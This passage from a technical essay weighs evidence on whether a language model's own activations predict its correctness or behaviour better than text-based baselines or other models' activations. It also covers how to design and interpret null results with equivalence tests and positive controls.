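In the main experiment, without Qwen3-32B, the advantage on disagreements was statistically significant for all nine combinations of target and factual dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%. This seems to be the lead as a percentage of the gap between the best external score and a perfect score of 1, not a difference of 0.05 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, for example, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap.

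A model's own activations had no such advantage on maths problems. On the MATH disagreements, the external probes did slightly better for every target, by 0.004 to 0.011. The direction was the same on GSM1K, but its subsets had only 142 to 216 questions.

On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth. The researchers think this reflects each model's attempt to recall the fact, since models differ in which facts they have learned. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can detect.

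In another experiment, the researchers kept only the names and nouns from each question, put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses", and trained probes on the target's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' lead over chance on the factual datasets. Much of the forecast may therefore depend on how familiar the model is with the things the question mentions.

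### Does selecting disagreements create the advantage?

The disagreement subset is an unusual sample that probably contains many borderline questions. A probe on the model's own activations might handle those better for reasons unrelated to privileged knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but that the external probes' scores fell further.

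This reply isn't conclusive, because selecting the questions this way also lowers the external scores. A perfect detector of Gemma's success would have an AUROC of 0 when predicting Llama's success on questions where only one of the two models succeeds. A weaker detector's score would drop less, but for the same reason.

Suppose that Gemma's activations contain a readable sign of Gemma's own success, while Llama's reflect only general difficulty. On questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, the probe on Gemma would tend to be wrong about Llama, while Llama's own probe would score about 0.5. Llama's activations would then appear to have an advantage, even though they contain nothing specific to Llama.

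However, selection can't easily produce an advantage if neither model's activations contain a sign of success specific to that model, because both probes would then rely on general difficulty and do about equally well on the disagreements. The maths results fit this, since the same selection gave no advantage there. The factual result is therefore good evidence that at least some models' activations contain a sign of their own success, but weaker evidence that all models' do.

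The sign is also weak. The published differences and percentages imply that the targets' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements when averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layers. Most of the best external probes scored near 0.5 on these questions.

An operator can't identify the disagreements without running both models and checking their answers. The figure for all questions is therefore the relevant one for a practical forecast, and it averages almost exactly zero over the 12 combinations of target and factual dataset in the table.

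Conditional probing on all questions, with the external model's activations as the baseline, would avoid the problem of selection.

### Weaker and stronger external readers

Earlier work had suggested that a model's activations add little to what can be predicted from the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a separate sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the encoder's AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a probe on Llama's hidden states.

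Much of the encoder's success came from recognising each question's subject, because Llama answered most questions correctly in some subjects and few in others. When Seo and colleagues tested both predictors on subjects that weren't in the training data, the encoder scored 0.576 and Llama's probe 0.703. Both scores fell sharply, but the difference between them rose from 0.062 to 0.128. On a set of questions that require longer answers, the difference fell from 0.153 to 0.067.

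Seo and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of the model's self-awareness. This assumes that the encoder captures everything relevant about the question except what is specific to Llama. But an encoder that small contains little general knowledge, so Llama's probe could do better because Llama contains more, as may have happened with Kazei's probes on PopQA. *Masked by Consensus* makes this explanation plausible, since it found that external models about the same size as the target nearly always matched it on full test sets.

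In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A model predicting itself can still draw on its own knowledge and internal processing, but because fine-tuning changes the model, this does not test probes on fixed activations.

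When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. To reduce the effect of that knowledge, they repeated the test with only the question. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Neither model predicted its own success better than the other model did.

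Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model. The tie is therefore limited evidence, since both models may have learned very little from the question. AUROC would be a better measure here.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the past answers of eight models. Given a question and Llama-3.1-8B's full response, it predicted whether the response was correct with an AUROC of 0.890. When trained only on Llama's answers, it scored 0.857. Past results from several models can therefore improve predictions about one of them without access to its activations. But this predictor takes the finished response as input, so it isn't forecasting the answer.

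Other studies of finished text also find that models reading another model's text do well. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, report that a smaller model reading the text could match or beat a detector on the writing model's own activations at locating where a false passage begins, but their test data for Mistral-7B contained only 57 of these starting points. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on observer models detected whether a response was supported by its source documents with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The study didn't test the writing models' own activations, so it doesn't show whether those would have done better.

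### Models trained to predict themselves

Some experiments ask a model to predict its own behaviour in words. In the best-known example, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. A second model was then trained to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. If the first model relied only on these examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second in predicting itself.

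On types of prompt that were not in the training data, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, by about 15 percentage points on average, so one model's greater ability can't explain the advantage. More training data didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

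Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning examples included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

A possible explanation is self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the model may internally compute its next word, "Fuji", and then report the second character, "u". Another model has to guess which mountain the first would choose. This advantage is limited for forecasting because it is close to the trivial case of reading off a model's next word.

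The failures fit this explanation. When asked about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a challenge would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

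#### Similar models and shared coordinates

Later papers question what a self-advantage means, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model and so can have an advantage in predicting itself without examining its own internal state. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' predictions are. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), it found that models predict similar models better, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves.

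*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests a different task. The researchers trained models to explain internal features and the effects of changing activations or inputs. Models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. But models also got better at explaining another model's features the more similar they were to it.

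*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for such results. A model already works with its own arrangement of activations, while an external model must first learn to translate them. This explanation applies less to *Masked by Consensus*, where each probe is trained on a single model's activations to predict a yes-or-no outcome.

More recent tests have given conflicting results. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CHIVE's claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. For both targets, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when those models were stronger. Some of that advantage may come from access to the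 model's written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

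## What would a negative result say about the state-space view?

Several tests have found no advantage for activations. Word counts did as well as Kirin's probe at comparing answers to the same question, tools for reading activations didn't improve forecasts on CHIVE's claims, and other models' activations often predicted a model's errors as well as the model's own activations did. Whether such results count against the state-space view depends on which of its four claims is at issue and on the kind of negative result.

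The table shows what five kinds of negative result imply for the four claims. A tie means that adding the activations to the baseline doesn't improve prediction. Equal scores aren't enough to show this, because the activations and the baseline can score equally when tested separately but predict better together. The first four rows assume enough data to rule out a gain large enough to matter. "Refutes" applies only to the target, kind of probe and activations tested.

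| Result | Determination | Summary | Readability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe is at chance | Leaves untouched | Weakens | Refutes | Refutes the readable form |
| It ties a simple text baseline | Leaves untouched | Weakens only if a stronger text reader does better | Leaves untouched | Weakens |
| It beats simple baselines but ties a strong text reader | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Refutes the strict form |
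| It ties another model's activations | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Refutes both forms |
| The interval is too wide to tell | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |

### Reasons for the verdicts

The determination claim is true by construction, so no probe can test it, and it would still hold if every probe scored at chance.

A probe that predicts no better than chance weakens the summary claim, because a probe should usually be able to extract some information from a hidden state that sums up what matters for the target. It can't refute the claim, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last hidden state almost surely still determines the text, so the information may be there in a form the probe can't extract. The result is also uninformative if the target depends only on later random draws, since no predictor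 could then beat chance. The test therefore needs at least one predictor, such as a text reader, that does beat chance.

If the probe ties with word counts and no text reader does better, word counts may capture everything predictable about the target, and the hidden state may still summarize that information well. If a stronger text reader does better, the text contains usable information that the probe failed to get from the hidden state, which counts against the claim that the hidden state is a good summary. If the hidden state is a good summary, we would expect the probe to tie with a strong text reader or another model, because two good predictors given the same text should make similar forecasts.

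A probe that performs no better than chance refutes the readability claim for the case tested. The results in the other rows don't refute it, because the probe does extract some information, and the claim can be true even if that information is also available elsewhere.

The specificity claim has two forms. In the strict form, no other model reading the same text could make the forecast equally well. In the readable form, a simple probe couldn't read the forecast equally well from any other model's activations. A tie with a fine-tuned text reader refutes the strict form, because the text reader is another model reading the same text. The readable form could still hold, since the target's activations might be the only place to get the forecast without training a whole network. A tie with a probe on another model's activations refutes both forms. If the probe on the target's activations performs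 at chance, the readable form is false, because a probe on another model's activations would do at least as well. A tie with word counts only weakens the readable form, because the test didn't check whether the same word counts can be read from another model's activations, though they very likely can.

None of the state-space view's four claims is that activations predict later computation better than the text does. If a strong text reader predicts it equally well, that is strong evidence against this idea, but the state-space view loses only its specificity claim.

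### The defender's replies

A defender of the state-space view can respond to a negative result by saying that the researcher read the wrong layer or token, that the probe was too weak, or that the state is spread over the cache, and each of these replies is sometimes correct.

A test can give a negative result because it reads the wrong layer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) give an example in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They used a synthetic reasoning task in which Qwen3.5-4B names several candidate answers before it settles on one. They trained a probe on the model's activations from just before it named a candidate it would not choose, to predict which candidate that would be. Guessing among the wrong candidates would be right 23.4% of the time. The probe was right 20.4% of the time at layer 16 and 90.6% at layer 20, so a study that read only layer 16 would have reported a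 null result.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a test that can't work at a particular token. The test scores how far a direction in the activations lies within a group of directions linked to moral content. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply, directions already known to belong to the group scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that marks the top 5% of random directions. A low score at that token therefore doesn't show whether any other direction belongs to the group. The activations there effectively vary in only about 15 directions, which gives the test little variation to measure.

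A probe may also fail to learn. In a follow-up, Han and colleagues trained a different kind of probe to predict the next candidate, and its training loss ended between 1.80 and 1.91, no better than the loss of about 1.79 from uniform guessing. They did not compute its accuracy because they don't count a probe's failure to train as a null result.

A negative result might only mean that the probe was too weak, but researchers can test for this. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states before it began reasoning. Accuracy on the training data rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new data stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, where guessing gives 17.6%, so the larger probes had only memorised more. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets up a more formal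 test of whether nonlinear and linear probes differ by less than 0.03 in partial correlation, on average over ten models.

The reply about the cache has the best theoretical support. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state in any one hidden state, because attention can look up earlier tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that next-token predictions relied most on recent positions, but that earlier positions were still informative. Even within one position, the state can be spread across layers, as in Shai and colleagues' network, where no single layer contained it.

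Another experiment by Han and colleagues fits this reply. They gave a probe access to all positions so far in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer was 40 points higher than that of always guessing the most common letter. But the model, task and positions also differed from those in the earlier experiment, so the wider access may not be the reason.

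### The critic's reply

A critic can accept every one of these cases and still object to the pattern. If researchers respond to each null result by trying a larger probe, another layer or more positions, they change the claim under test each time. Once they allow all the activations and an unlimited probe, they are left with the determination claim, which the text satisfies equally well, so a state-space view defended this way against every null result predicts nothing.

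*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, which holds that a network implements an algorithm if one can map its activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing either has matching effects on the output. Under fairly weak assumptions, some map fits any network to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps reached 100% agreement even on language models with random weights. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence about how a network works unless the researcher has limited the maps in advance.

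Although the critic is right about the state-space view as a whole, the defender is often right about a particular null result. To settle a case, the defender has to agree to an analysis plan before anyone sees the labels. Besides the usual items, the plan has to state which kind of probe is allowed, which layers and positions it may read, what fallbacks are permitted, and which result would count as failure.

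Such a plan can allow repairs to the method. Han and colleagues first looked for an early answer on MMLU with a method that failed its own check, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They allowed themselves one redesign, which changed only how they represented the answer options. They examined the real hidden states only after the redesigned method passed the check. The probe was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and they reported that they hadn't detected the answer, without claiming it was absent.

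A defender who holds that a single hidden state is a state in the dynamical sense can also commit to a more direct test. Teoh and colleagues train a small network to predict the next hidden state from the present one and the next token:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

If the next hidden state can be predicted exactly from $h_t$ and the next token, and $h_t$ also gives the correct next-token probabilities, then $h_t$ is provably a belief state. One can generate the rest of the text from it by repeatedly decoding a token and updating the state with that token. The test is informative only if the predictor is small, because an unlimited one could recover the whole text from $h_t$ and rerun the model. If a predictor of the agreed size did badly on an ordinary transformer, that would be evidence against treating the transformer's last hidden state as its whole state.

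### Excluding a gain that matters

If a probe's gain doesn't differ significantly from zero, there may be no gain, or the test may have had too little data to detect one. A standard significance test can't distinguish these cases (Harms and Lakens, 2018, *Making 'null effects' informative*). The usual remedy is an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then runs one test against positive effects of at least that size and another against negative ones. If both tests reject those effects at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies between the two bounds, the researcher can treat the effect as practically zero.

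The upper bound on the gain over a baseline matters most, because extra input can't make the best predictor worse. Suppose 0.05 in AUROC is the smallest gain that matters. The first interval below is the one Kirin reports with question features in the baseline, and the others are invented.

| 95% interval for the gain | Contains 0? | Contains 0.05? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.006 to 0.109 | Yes | Yes | Neither shows nor excludes a gain that matters |
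| −0.02 to 0.03 | Yes | No | Excludes a gain that matters |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | No | No | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| 0.06 to 0.12 | No | No | There is a gain that matters |

The first two intervals both contain zero, so both results could be called negative, but only the second counts against the defender's view. A 90% interval would narrow the first to roughly 0.00 to 0.10, which still contains 0.05.

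Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone could pick a margin of 0.11 after seeing the first interval and declare that the activations add nothing important, even though the interval excluded only gains that few people expected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its null results would satisfy, but treats these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be. One was ±0.427 standard deviations, which the paper calls too wide for a null result.

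#### Enough rare outcomes

The same paper takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect a test has an 80% chance of detecting. The first interval implies a standard error of about 0.029, so that test could reliably detect only gains of about 0.08 or more.

That test had 59 wrong answers among 735. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of wrong answers, a test would need about 160 wrong answers, or about 2,000 held-out answers at the same error rate, to have an 80% chance of excluding a gain of 0.05 when the true gain is zero. Excluding a gain of 0.02 with the same probability would require about 1,000 wrong answers. These figures are rough, but a researcher can estimate them from a small pilot before running the full test.

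*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compared two methods using only two random seeds each and an equivalence margin of ±0.01. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, too wide to show equivalence. With so few runs, the chance of showing equivalence was only a few per cent even if the methods were identical.

Related test items also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a null result with a smallest detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations, but notes that its 195 test items came from only 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt were completely redundant, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54 standard deviations.

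### Positive controls

Even a narrow interval around zero doesn't show that the procedure could have found a gain. A positive control checks this by running the same procedure on a case where the answer is known.

In the simplest kind, researchers add a known signal to the model's activations. For example, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's embedding to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states in their synthetic task and retrained the probe.

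| Hidden states | Accuracy in predicting the final answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 18.6% |
| Unaltered | 22.1% |
| With the planted signal at 3% strength | 24.9% |
| At 10% strength | 31.7% |
| At full strength | 97.5% |

The probe could clearly detect a planted answer, but its negative result is evidence only against signals that resemble the planted one. The model may encode its answer in another form. A planted signal can also show that a test is insensitive. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), detection became reliable only when the injected signal was about 7.7 times the level measured in the real data.

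#### A state that the current input doesn't reveal

A better control for the state-space view is a network that has to keep track of something it can't read from its current input. One example is a small transformer that receives a list of attempted moves through a grid with walls and, at each step, a report of which neighbouring cells are walls, but never its coordinates. The researcher knows the true position at every step and can train a probe to predict it.

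The walls matter because in an open grid, subtracting the number of left moves from the number of right moves gives the column, so a linear classifier on word counts would do as well as any probe. Suppose there is a wall to the right of column 5, and column 4 is open on both sides. From column 5, the moves "right, left" end in column 4 because the wall blocks the first move, while "left, right" ends back in column 5. Both inputs contain the same moves and wall reports in a different order, so word counts can't distinguish them.

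If the probe improves on word counts here but not on the real target, the null result on the real target is more convincing. If it doesn't improve on them here either, the null result may only reflect a poor procedure. This test requires a network that keeps its position in readable form, which ordinary next-token training doesn't ensure. Teoh and colleagues' training method could produce suitable networks, because it penalizes poor predictions of the next hidden state and so pushes the network towards a belief state. A large language model might still store its state less accessibly than a small network does.

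#### A null with all the parts

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combines an equivalence test with positive controls, although it studies what models report rather than what activations predict. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models in some runs and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC of their answers was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

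A model fine-tuned to report such changes was right in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, so the procedure could detect a model that had the ability. Linear probes also detected the change in the activations of two models, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so those activations contained information the models could have reported. The negative result is convincing for yes-or-no answers but doesn't extend to all of the models' output. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

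### When a positive result says little

A positive result against a weak baseline doesn't confirm the view either. In Han and colleagues' synthetic task, probes identified the final answer only 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but 85.7% of the time one token before. Beating chance at that point doesn't show that the model had reached a decision, because the probes may have been detecting the next word. Just before the model named a candidate that it would not choose, they mostly detected the next word, identifying that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1%.

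How much a result should change one's mind depends on how likely it would be if the view were false. Suppose the rival to the specificity claim is that the model merely extracts more information from the text than word counts do. Suppose also that a probe would beat word counts with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if the rival is. Someone who started at even odds should then be only 51% confident in the claim after a positive result. Now suppose the baseline is another model's activations, and the probability of a clear gain is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if the rival is. A gain would raise that person's confidence from 50% to 91%, and a well-powered null would lower it to 34%.
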